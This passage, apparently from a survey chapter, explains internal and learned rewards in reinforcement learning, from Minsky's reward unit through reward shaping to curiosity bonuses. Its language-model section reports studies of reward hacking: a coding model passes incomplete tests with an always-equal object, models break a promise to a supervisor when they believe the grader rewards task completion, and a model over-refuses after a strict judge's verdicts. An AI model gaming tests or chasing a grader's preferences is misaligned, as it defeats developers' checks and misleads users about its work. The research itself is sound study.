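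The same connection lets a reward sustain itself. Minsky writes that "something must be done to stabilize the system" against this positive feedback, but does not say what. He suggests this difficulty may explain why experimenters find it hard to demonstrate long chains of this kind in lower animals.

He gives no equation for U, but his averaging rule can stand in for one. Let u be the reward that U gives for the open door, and let g be the fraction of it that comes back through Z_U as a fresh reward for the same sight. This could happen if the machine simply stays in front of the door, so that the reward for one look arrives just after the next. Once the Trainer has gone, each round changes u by

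u ← θu + (1 − θ)·g·u

which multiplies u by k = θ + (1 − θ)g. Without the feedback connection, g is 0 and k equals θ, so with θ = 0.9 the reward fades by a tenth each round. If g is 1, k is also 1, and the door keeps its full value forever although nobody rewards it. If g is 1.5, k is 1.05, and the value doubles about every 14 rounds.

Minsky also warns that the machine's values "may drift to a nonadaptive condition". For example, if a red lamp happened to be on during several early successes, U would start to reward the lamp and then, because of the feedback connection, whatever usually comes before it. He explains elsewhere in the paper that such mistakes are hard to undo because a learner builds later generalisations on earlier ones, and may even store its memories in terms of them. Giving up an old idea therefore means translating or abandoning everything that rests on it. He advises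 choosing the machine's early training very shrewdly.

### Persistence against correction

The number k, the fraction of its strength that an internal reward keeps in each unrewarded round, determines how long the machine can do without its Trainer:

| k | Left after 5 rounds | Left after 20 rounds | Rounds until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | almost nothing | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 7 |
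| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 69 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | never |

At k = 0.9, the machine has lost most of what the Trainer taught it after 20 rounds. At k = 1, it loses nothing, but its mistakes also go uncorrected. Its lessons about the lit room and the red lamp fade at the same rate, because without signals from the Trainer it cannot tell a good lesson from a bad one. The value of k therefore determines how long both useful lessons and mistakes last.

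Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Alignment by Socialization*. In their model, an agent first learns from people to observe a rule of conduct, then moves to a training environment that rewards only finishing the task. That environment is harsher than a silent Trainer because it rewards the opposite behaviour. One of their learners moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation, which is Minsky's rule with θ = 0.9. After at most seven exposures to the new environment, this learner is more likely to break the rule of conduct than follow it, however long its earlier lessons lasted.

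Another learner weights every experience equally, however old. After 1,000 lessons from people, it takes 1,000 exposures to the task-only environment to reverse what it learned, although an evaluator who checks one decision per exposure will more likely than not see a violation within 37 exposures. Equal weighting also makes early bad lessons slow to correct. When the learner started with about 14 exposures to the task-only environment in each situation, it still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human reward. A small neural network that trained only on its latest observation fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

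Part of the problem comes from treating a missing reward as a reward of zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves. The agent sees no more rewards, but the supervisor would still give the same ones if present. An agent can update its internal reward while the supervisor is there and hold it constant otherwise. In effect, k is 1 during absences and lower when a supervisor is present but withholds a reward.

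Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used a simulated plant-watering robot to compare ways of handling missing rewards. The robot gets +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only when it asks for monitoring, and it loses 0.2 for each request, so the best policy is to learn the job and then stop asking. When the robot counted unseen rewards as zero, it kept asking all the time. When it discarded the steps without a visible reward, it asked whenever it watered a plant. A third version, which trained a model to predict the reward and used the prediction on every step, soon stopped asking and watered the plants properly.

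### The caregiver who leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a unit much like U to study how people keep the values they learned from a caregiver once the caregiver is no longer around. Their agent is a triangle on a 5×5 grid with a green square and three obstacles, all in random positions. It can turn on the spot or move forward. Each forward move carries a penalty of 0.045, and during the first phase of training the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the agent reaches the green square. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and γ is 0.99.

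The total reward on each step is

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

Here U stands for utility, not Minsky's unit. R_e is the penalty for moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The external reward is R_e + P·R_s, and the internal weight β is 1 − P, which is 0 until the caregiver leaves and 1 from then on. Because the internal reward replaces the caregiver's reward, the agent cannot neglect the caregiver's goal in favour of its own reward while the caregiver is there.

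The internal reward comes from a neural network that predicts the caregiver's reward for a given state and action, trained on the rewards the agent collected in the first phase. The caregiver gives no reward on most steps, so Rong and Kleiman-Weiner balanced the training examples to help the network learn the rare rewards of 0.4.

The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An agent without the internal model soon stopped reaching the green square, and its performance fell to zero. Stopping made sense because a trip of four forward moves, which had brought 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, now brought −0.18, while turning on the spot carried no penalty. The agent with the internal model kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

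The internal model also let the agent keep learning without the caregiver. In a second test, the agent trained with the caregiver on grids with one obstacle, then practised for another 6,000 episodes on grids with five, guided only by the internal reward. It did significantly better on new five-obstacle grids than an agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of an agent that received the caregiver's real rewards on the harder grids, although ten runs per agent may have been too few to detect a small difference.

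The reward model may have transferred better than the policy because its task is easier. The policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right, and an extra obstacle can disrupt that sequence. The reward model only has to recognise when a move ends on the green square, which looks much the same however many obstacles there are.

The same thing happened when the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping someone else. The caregiver gave the reward when a second player reached the green square, which that player could do only if the agent first moved a boulder out of the way. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, the agent with the internal model kept moving boulders, while the one without it stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the choice of what to reward matters. A caregiver who praised the agent for lifting the boulder might produce an agent that moves boulders for its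 own sake.

The experiment supports Minsky's claim that a machine can detach itself from its Trainer, but it does not test his feedback problem. The reward model learns only from the caregiver's rewards, not from its own output, so it has no equivalent of Z_U. The agent's value function does the chaining instead by passing predicted rewards back to earlier situations, and γ keeps those predictions from sustaining themselves. The reward model corresponds to k = 1, and after the caregiver leaves it does not fade and nothing corrects it.

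### When the learned reward is wrong

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment with a reward model trained on only one twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. The agent had learned to travel in loops that never touched the green square, because the reward model's predictions were inconsistent and looping let the agent accumulate reward from the errors.

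The errors need not be large. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.1 for each forward move in some loop. Five such moves bring 5 × (0.1 − 0.045) = 0.275, while five forward moves that end on the green square bring 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175. By the model's predictions, the agent then does better to keep looping than to reach the green square.

More time with the caregiver made such errors much rarer. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's tests, each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's squared error about tenfold. If that rate also held for smaller amounts of data, a model with a twelfth of the data would have an error several thousand times larger. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when one more lesson would help it less than it would burden the caregiver. The learner can estimate only poorly how much a lesson would help, because that depends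 on situations it has not met yet.

Plenty of data does not help if none of it covers the case that matters. Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed this by letting their robot see rewards only in the left half of a room. Its reward model carried over well to the right half, where the robot watered plants about as well as it did in the left. They then added cacti, which must not be watered, to the right half only. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though cacti looked different in its input. It had never seen the penalty for watering a cactus, and the most similar thing it had seen was a plant that needed water.

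To remedy this, they trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting points, so that the models' predictions would be similar for familiar plants and differ for strange ones. The robot then cautiously chose the policy with the best average result under the worst five of ten models drawn from the 500, or the best result under the single worst. In a test with unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half, a robot with one reward model watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robots watered the new kind about a fifth as often, and watered the ordinary plants slightly more than the robot with one model did. The drawback is that a cautious robot will also neglect a new plant that does need water.

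### Language models that learn what their graders accept

Language models trained by reinforcement learning do not usually have a separate unit like U, but they can still learn what their grader rewards and apply that knowledge where the grader is absent.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another language model as the judge. The judge gave a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judge had to be strict to teach the models to hold back when unsure. One judge accepted only answers it rated above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, though it put the chance that this was right at 0.96.

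The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, on questions it had never seen, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time, so it had not forgotten the capitals it refused to name.

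To check that those few verdicts were responsible, they built a grader with fixed verdicts and changed only its treatment of the 12 answers. With none rejected, the model refused 31% of the former-state capitals in the test. With four rejected it refused 85%, and with all 12 rejected 97%. The model also refused most of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. Verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to other questions. If a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually repeated the mistake only on that question. Much as with the cacti, a few rewards taught the model a rule about a whole category, and no later reward corrected it.

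In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns about a flawed grader before exploiting it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open programming model, on coding problems with an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass by cheating. One trick was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether the programs really worked.

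At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how to get around them. Two other language models scored the replies. The model's ability to judge correctness rose above a set threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict test results at about step 47, and its ability to describe a way around the tests at about step 103. Frequent cheating began only at about step 164. By the end, the model's programs passed 86% of the flawed tests and 12% of the complete ones.

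Beigi and colleagues then made copies of the model at about step 180 and changed the reward. They rewarded one copy using the complete tests, and its rate of cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Its score on the questions about the grader stayed near 0.73. When the flawed tests returned 80 steps later, it took 22 steps to start cheating frequently again, compared with 164 the first time. A copy that received random rewards lost most of what it had learned about the grader within 70 steps, perhaps because there was no longer anything consistent to predict.

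The quick return to cheating does not prove that a lasting model of the grader caused it, since the skill at writing the tricks would also have lasted. Better evidence comes from a test that removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The removal also reduced some honest solutions that did well on the flawed tests, so its effect was not limited to cheating. The experiment covers only coding with three known loopholes, and results may differ on other tasks.

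Measured by k, a correct reward left the model's knowledge of the old grader almost intact and changed only whether the model used it. A test of the model's behaviour under the correct reward would have found very little cheating.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this kind of dependence without waiting for the reward to change. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

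A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. This difference is more informative than either figure alone, because reading so many documents about honesty seems to have made the models more honest in general. In tests of coding style, the documents described a grader whose preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

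None of these models received a reward during the test. They acted on a learned prediction of what a grader would reward, which is the role Minsky gave to U. As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the designers, so training cannot distinguish them. The prediction can also be wrong. OpenAI describes a case in which a model correctly identifies a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly predicts that following them will be rewarded.

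## The bicycle that rode in circles, and which added rewards are safe

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent travelled in loops because its learned reward model contained errors. In 1998 a simulated bicycle also rode in loops, although its designers had written the reward themselves and it worked exactly as written. They had added a shaping reward for progress towards a goal, and the agent could earn more of it by circling than by reaching the goal.

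### Learning to ride

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task. At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only reward was a punishment for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. After about 500 falls, however, the average agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

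This sparse reward was enough for balancing because a beginner soon falls, so it learns something from every attempt. But a bicycle that wanders at random hardly ever reaches a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not punish it for riding away. They reported that the agent then circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

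To see why the agent rode in circles, suppose it earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal. Half of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings it 40 metres closer, and the other half takes it 40 metres back without penalty, so each lap earns 40 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. The agent passes that total on its 26th lap and can keep circling indefinitely. If it also loses a point for each metre it moves away, a lap earns nothing.

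Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the circling on the missing punishment. They later got the bicycle to its target with one neural network to balance and another to steer.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four places with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, the move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. To encourage the agent, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move right except the one into the goal. Those moves now give 2 and a move left still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip and gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for each move left, a round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

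### Rewarding the difference

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this repair. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which might stand for closeness to the goal. The added reward for a move is

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and γ is 1. The theorem is that a policy is best with F added if and only if it is best without it.

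The proof takes only addition. Suppose the agent passes through four states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. On a path of T steps, only γᵀΦ(last) − Φ₀ remains. The γᵀΦ(last) term is 0 if the task ends in a state with potential 0. It also shrinks to 0 if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases only −Φ₀ is left, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

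A loop that returns to its starting state after n steps adds γⁿΦ₀ − Φ₀, which is 0 without a discount. A discount makes this sum nonzero, but the rewards added on the rest of the path make up the difference, so the whole path adds −Φ₀ however many loops the agent makes.

The earlier example, in which an agent starts five steps from a goal worth 1 with γ = 0.9, shows how much the subtraction matters. Let Φ be the number of steps of progress, from 0 at the start to 4 one step short of the goal, except that Φ is 0 at the goal, where the task ends. The table compares F with a simpler reward equal to Φ(next).

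| What the agent does | External return | Return from F | Return from Φ(next) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 0.656 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Stops one step short and stays there | 0 | 0 | 34.4 |
| Never leaves the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With F, walking to the goal is best. On the way, the agent collects 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and if it then stops, it loses 0.4 on every step until the gains are gone. If the added reward is Φ(next) alone, stopping there earns the agent 4 on every step forever. Even a small weight on Φ(next) can cause this. If the goal's own potential were 5, the agent would also earn a bonus for arriving, but it would still do better to stop one step short whenever the weight exceeded about 0.03.

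### Choosing a potential

With F added, the value of each action becomes its old value minus Φ(now). Φ(now) is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the value of any policy shifts by this same amount, so a nearly best policy also stays nearly best.

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the example, the start is worth 0.656 and the next position 0.729. A step forward earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and standing still earns 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.656 = −0.066. The agent can then recognise a wasted step immediately. An adaptive critic provides the same internal reinforcement, but it has to learn its potentials as it goes.

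Designers rarely know the true values, but a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues tested an agent crossing a grid on which 80% of moves went as intended and the rest went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, and the potential was the negative of the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential rose by the same amount with each flag. For a route estimated at 40 steps, it started at −36 and rose by 8 each time. They report that such potentials can reduce learning time substantially.

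*Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) describes Wiewiora's proof that adding the shaping reward F is equivalent to starting the agent's value estimates at the potential Φ. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for each state and explore according to the differences between actions' estimated values. For these agents, Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the initial value function therefore has the same effect as potential-based shaping.

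The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent learns, and a poor potential can slow learning down. Even adding the same constant to every potential can change the speed. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that stands still five steps away earns 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 per step. If Φ is 10 minus the distance, it loses 0.5 per step instead. The best policy is the same in both cases, but an agent whose reward estimates start at zero will take longer to learn not to stand still in the first case.

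Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments. It may leave the best policy unchanged in others, so a designer who knows the environment has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successes in robotics have come from simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

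### Where the guarantee stops

The proof needs the potential at the end of the task to be 0. Without a discount, any other number would also work if every ending had the same one. With a discount, a positive potential at the end is worth more the sooner the agent finishes, even if every ending has the same one. Suppose the task in the example can also end at a locked gate, four steps from the start, and the designer gives the gate a potential of 4 because it is close to the goal. Ending there leaves the agent with 0.9⁴ × 4, or about 2.6, which is four times what the goal is worth. Giving the gate a potential of 0 solves the problem.

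Time limits create the same problem, but it is harder to see. With no discount, an agent that waits one step short of the goal until time runs out keeps its 4 points, whereas reaching the goal gives it 1. The designer has to deduct the remaining potential when time runs out, as at any other ending.

Useful advice often is not written as a potential. On a grid with the goal at the bottom right, for example, someone might want to reward every move right or down. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed having the agent learn a potential from such advice, and argued that the best policy would not change if the potential started at 0. Behboudian and colleagues showed that it can change. The method trains Φ(now) towards γΦ(next) minus the advice, so once the potential is learned, the added reward γΦ(next) − Φ(now) equals the raw advice. The potential also depends on both the state and the action, so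 it no longer shifts the values of all actions in a state equally.

Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the best policy, but the corrected method no longer learned faster from good advice. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, by an amount that decays to zero over training. In their tests, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the best policy with misleading advice.

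### Taking back an internal bonus

Ng and colleagues' theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state. A novelty bonus depends on the agent's history, since the same room earns a large bonus on the first visit and a small one on the tenth, and the component that computes the bonus may itself be learning. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to such bonuses. The cancellation works whatever the potential depends on, as long as a state's potential has the same value when the agent arrives as when it leaves. A designer can then keep the best policy unchanged by making sure that the amount left over at the end does not depend on what the agent did.

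In its simplest form, their method gives each bonus as it is earned and subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. Suppose the button from the earlier example gives 0.1 per press, and the agent presses it three times before walking to the goal. The three presses are worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271 at the start. The last step is the eighth, where rewards are multiplied by 0.9⁷, or 0.478, so the deduction must be 0.271/0.478 = 0.567. The agent's total is then 0.478, the same as without the bonuses, so it does better by going straight to the goal, which is worth 0.656.

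This works only if the task ends. An agent that pressed forever would collect 1 and never reach the deduction. The proofs cover tasks that end. A time limit of 20 steps would be enough here, because an agent that pressed until the limit would end up with 0.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and in Cliff Walking it must get past a drop. The method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

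A follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), generalises this into reward matching, which cancels each bonus with later deductions that need not wait until the last step. The paper also proves that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies fits this pattern. In tests in the same grid worlds, the method again kept agents away from the worse policies.

The timing of the deduction involves a trade-off. If a deduction of 0.111 follows each 0.1 bonus one step later, both pressing the button and exploring for novelty soon look worthless. Waiting until the end gives the bonus time to guide the agent, but the deduction must then be larger to make up for the discount. With γ = 0.99, the deduction must be 2.7 times the size of a bonus from 100 steps earlier to cancel it, and about 150 times the size of one from 500 steps earlier. Until an agent links the large deduction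 to the small bonuses, it can spend a long time chasing the bonuses. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* therefore claims only that agents that have already converged to a best policy cannot hack the reward.

### Choosing an internal reward by its results

Preserving the best policy is of little use to an agent that cannot find or carry out that policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, start from the agent's actual performance instead. In what they call the optimal reward problem, the designer has a way to score an agent's whole lifetime, a set of possible environments, and a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the agent learns from that reward in environments drawn from the set, and the designer records the score:

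best reward = the candidate whose agent earns the highest average external return

The agent never receives the score unless the candidate reward includes it. Since the external reward is one of the candidates, the winning candidate can't do worse on average than the external reward, at least in the environments the designer had in mind.

One of their test environments is a 3×3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent lives for 10,000 steps, and its score is the number of worms it eats. It can see a worm only when standing on it. It records where each action has led and plans from that record as if its current view were a complete description of the environment. It does not remember which corridors it has already searched.

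The candidates combine a reward for eating with an internal reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action it last took there one step ago earns 0, and one it last took there 100 steps ago earns 0.99.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on internal reward | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
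| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best candidate found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating found about one worm in its life. After its first meal, it estimated some chance of finding another worm in the same spot, so it kept going back. Each failure lowered the estimate, but never to zero, and the agent's model assumed that untried actions led nowhere. The next worm was always in another corridor, so the agent waited where no worm would appear. An agent that moved at random did far better because it kept moving.

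In the weighted sum, the best candidate has β = 0.989/0.147, or about 6.7. It rewards the agent much more for doing something it has not done lately than for eating, and as a result the agent eats nearly 400 times as much. A potential-based reward could not achieve this, because it would not change the agent's preference for the empty corridor. Singh and colleagues add that a shaping reward's influence fades as the agent learns, whereas this agent has to keep exploring for its whole life.

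### Limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that an agent with limited memory, planning or learning time can often serve its designer better by pursuing a goal different from the designer's. They tested limited memory in the same corridors over 200,000 steps, then tried two environments that the agent's model could not represent properly. One had a dark room where the agent could not tell two positions apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. The table gives worms per 1,000 steps.

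| Environment | Random moves | External reward only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, worm hidden | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the corridor environment, the reference agent remembers which corridors it has searched. In the other two environments, it always takes the long way around the trouble spot. The agent trained only on worms kept walking into the dark room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

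The best reward for the dark room included a heavy penalty for places where the agent's predictions kept failing and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried, so the agent learned about the room and then avoided it. The reward found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, and vice versa. A version with the weights rounded to 0.25 for worms, −1 for prediction errors and 0.05 for rarely tried actions also worked well. This is a small test of transfer, but it reduces the likelihood that the search had just fitted the quirks of one grid.

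The most informative experiment varied how far ahead the agent could plan. This time the agent could see the worm, and it needed to plan at most eight steps ahead to reach and eat it. With no planning, the agent behaved randomly under either reward. With a horizon of eight or more steps, the external reward was optimal, so no internal reward could improve on it. At horizons in between, the internal reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

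Sorg and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the agent becomes less limited. The best internal reward therefore depends on the agent as much as on the task. If a designer tunes a strong exploration bonus for a short-sighted agent and keeps it after improving the agent's planning, the bonus may only distract the agent.

Learning time is another limit. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent spent 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which held food only during the second half. The best reward function they found gave the agent −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 in other situations when it was hungry. The agent therefore spent the first half opening empty boxes, and when food arrived it had already learned where the boxes were and how to use them.

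Some of the other candidate reward functions led the agent to keep both boxes open even more often, but then it did not take the time to eat. These agents behaved like the one that never leaves the button, and the search rejected their reward functions because they scored low. This protection took a lot of computation, since the search had to try 54,000 reward functions in simulated lifetimes.

### Learning the internal reward

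Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with learning. Their agent has two sets of adjustable numbers: θ, which determines its policy, and η, which determines its internal reward. It alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + a small step that raises the return from r_ext + β·r_int

η ← η + a small step that raises the external return of the new policy

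The second update works backwards through the first to estimate how a slight change in the internal reward would have changed the policy, and whether the changed policy would have earned more external reward. A bonus for an action grows if it pushes the policy towards higher scores and shrinks if it pushes the policy towards lower ones. The policy is trained to maximise the sum of both rewards, but the internal reward is trained only to increase the external one.

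Zheng and colleagues added this to standard learning methods for Atari games and simulated robots, and it improved performance on most but not all of the tasks. The method evaluates the internal reward only by the effect of the latest policy update, so it tends to miss a bonus whose benefit comes much later, such as one for opening empty boxes. In 2020 Zheng and a larger group addressed this by training the internal reward on the external return over many agents' whole lifetimes. In small test environments, the resulting rewards encouraged useful exploration, and they still worked for other kinds of learning agent and when the effects of actions changed.

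Both updates need some external reward. If the agent never scores, the second update cannot learn which bonuses help, so the method is weakest on the sparse tasks where designers most want an internal reward. The method also inherits any flaw in the external reward. For example, if a chess program's score counts captures instead of wins, the method will favour internal rewards that lead to captures.

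## Curiosity bonuses in Atari games

An internal reward that learns from external results cannot help an agent that never scores, and early agents almost never scored in Montezuma's Revenge. In this Atari game, the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys, opening doors and avoiding traps. The first level has 24 rooms. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the player must collect three of the four keys to pass it and save two of them until the third-to-last room, which means visiting at least 15 rooms.

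DQN was the first program to reach human level on a large number of Atari games, but it scored 0% of the human average on Montezuma's Revenge, the only game where it did so, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*. It explored by occasionally choosing a random action (ε-greedy). *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Even in perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, so an agent that finds one learns little about how it got there. Stronger learning algorithms later reached about 2,500 points without a curiosity bonus, roughly half the human average of 4,753.

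### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

r_int = 1/√N

The first visit gives a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The formula uses a square root because the error in an average of N observations shrinks as 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a place. This bonus fades more slowly than 1/N. If the button from the first example gave a bonus of 0.36/√N, the agent would press it 30 times before leaving for the goal, compared with five times for 0.36/N.

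Counting fails on a video game because almost every screen is new. If a skull has moved by one pixel, N is 1 again and the bonus never falls. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced the pseudo-count to solve this. A model first estimates the probability ρ of the current screen from the screens it has seen so far. It then trains on this screen once and gives a new, higher probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is approximately

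N = ρ/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.020, the screen counts as visited once and earns a bonus of 1. If the probability rises only to 0.011, the screen counts as visited ten times and earns a bonus of 0.32. A screen the agent has never seen can have a high count if it resembles familiar ones.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the model has to learn more slowly as it gathers experience. A model that moved a fixed fraction of the way towards each screen it saw would raise ρ by about the same amount on the thousandth visit as on the hundredth, so the pseudo-count would stop growing and the bonus would stop fading.

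Adding this bonus to DQN in 2016 produced an agent that explored 15 rooms, averaged about 3,700 points and once reached 6,600.

### Rewarding failed predictions

Minsky's unit U rewarded the machine for sights it had learned to associate with reward, whereas a curiosity bonus rewards the agent when its predictions are wrong. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, one network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, its features. A second network predicts the features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and real features. The second network then trains on what happened, so the bonus for a transition that the agent repeats disappears as the transition becomes predictable.

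Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Inverse-dynamics features worked better. To get them, the experimenters trained the first network to infer the agent's action from two successive screens, so it kept the things the agent could affect. Features from a random, untrained network did almost as well.

Burda and colleagues trained these agents without any external reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents outscored a random player in 70 to 75% of the Atari games. One reason is that the games are designed to show new scenes as the player advances. Another is that losing a life sends the agent back to an opening it already knows, so it learns to stay alive.

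However, the match with the score depends on how the games happen to be designed, and it fails in some of them. In Pong, the curious agent tried to prolong the rally rather than win the point. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues suspected that randomness would defeat this bonus, so they tested it in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it got an external reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, the agent usually learned to reach it every time.

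The experimenters then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. They describe the effect on learning as drastic but do not quantify it in their text. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

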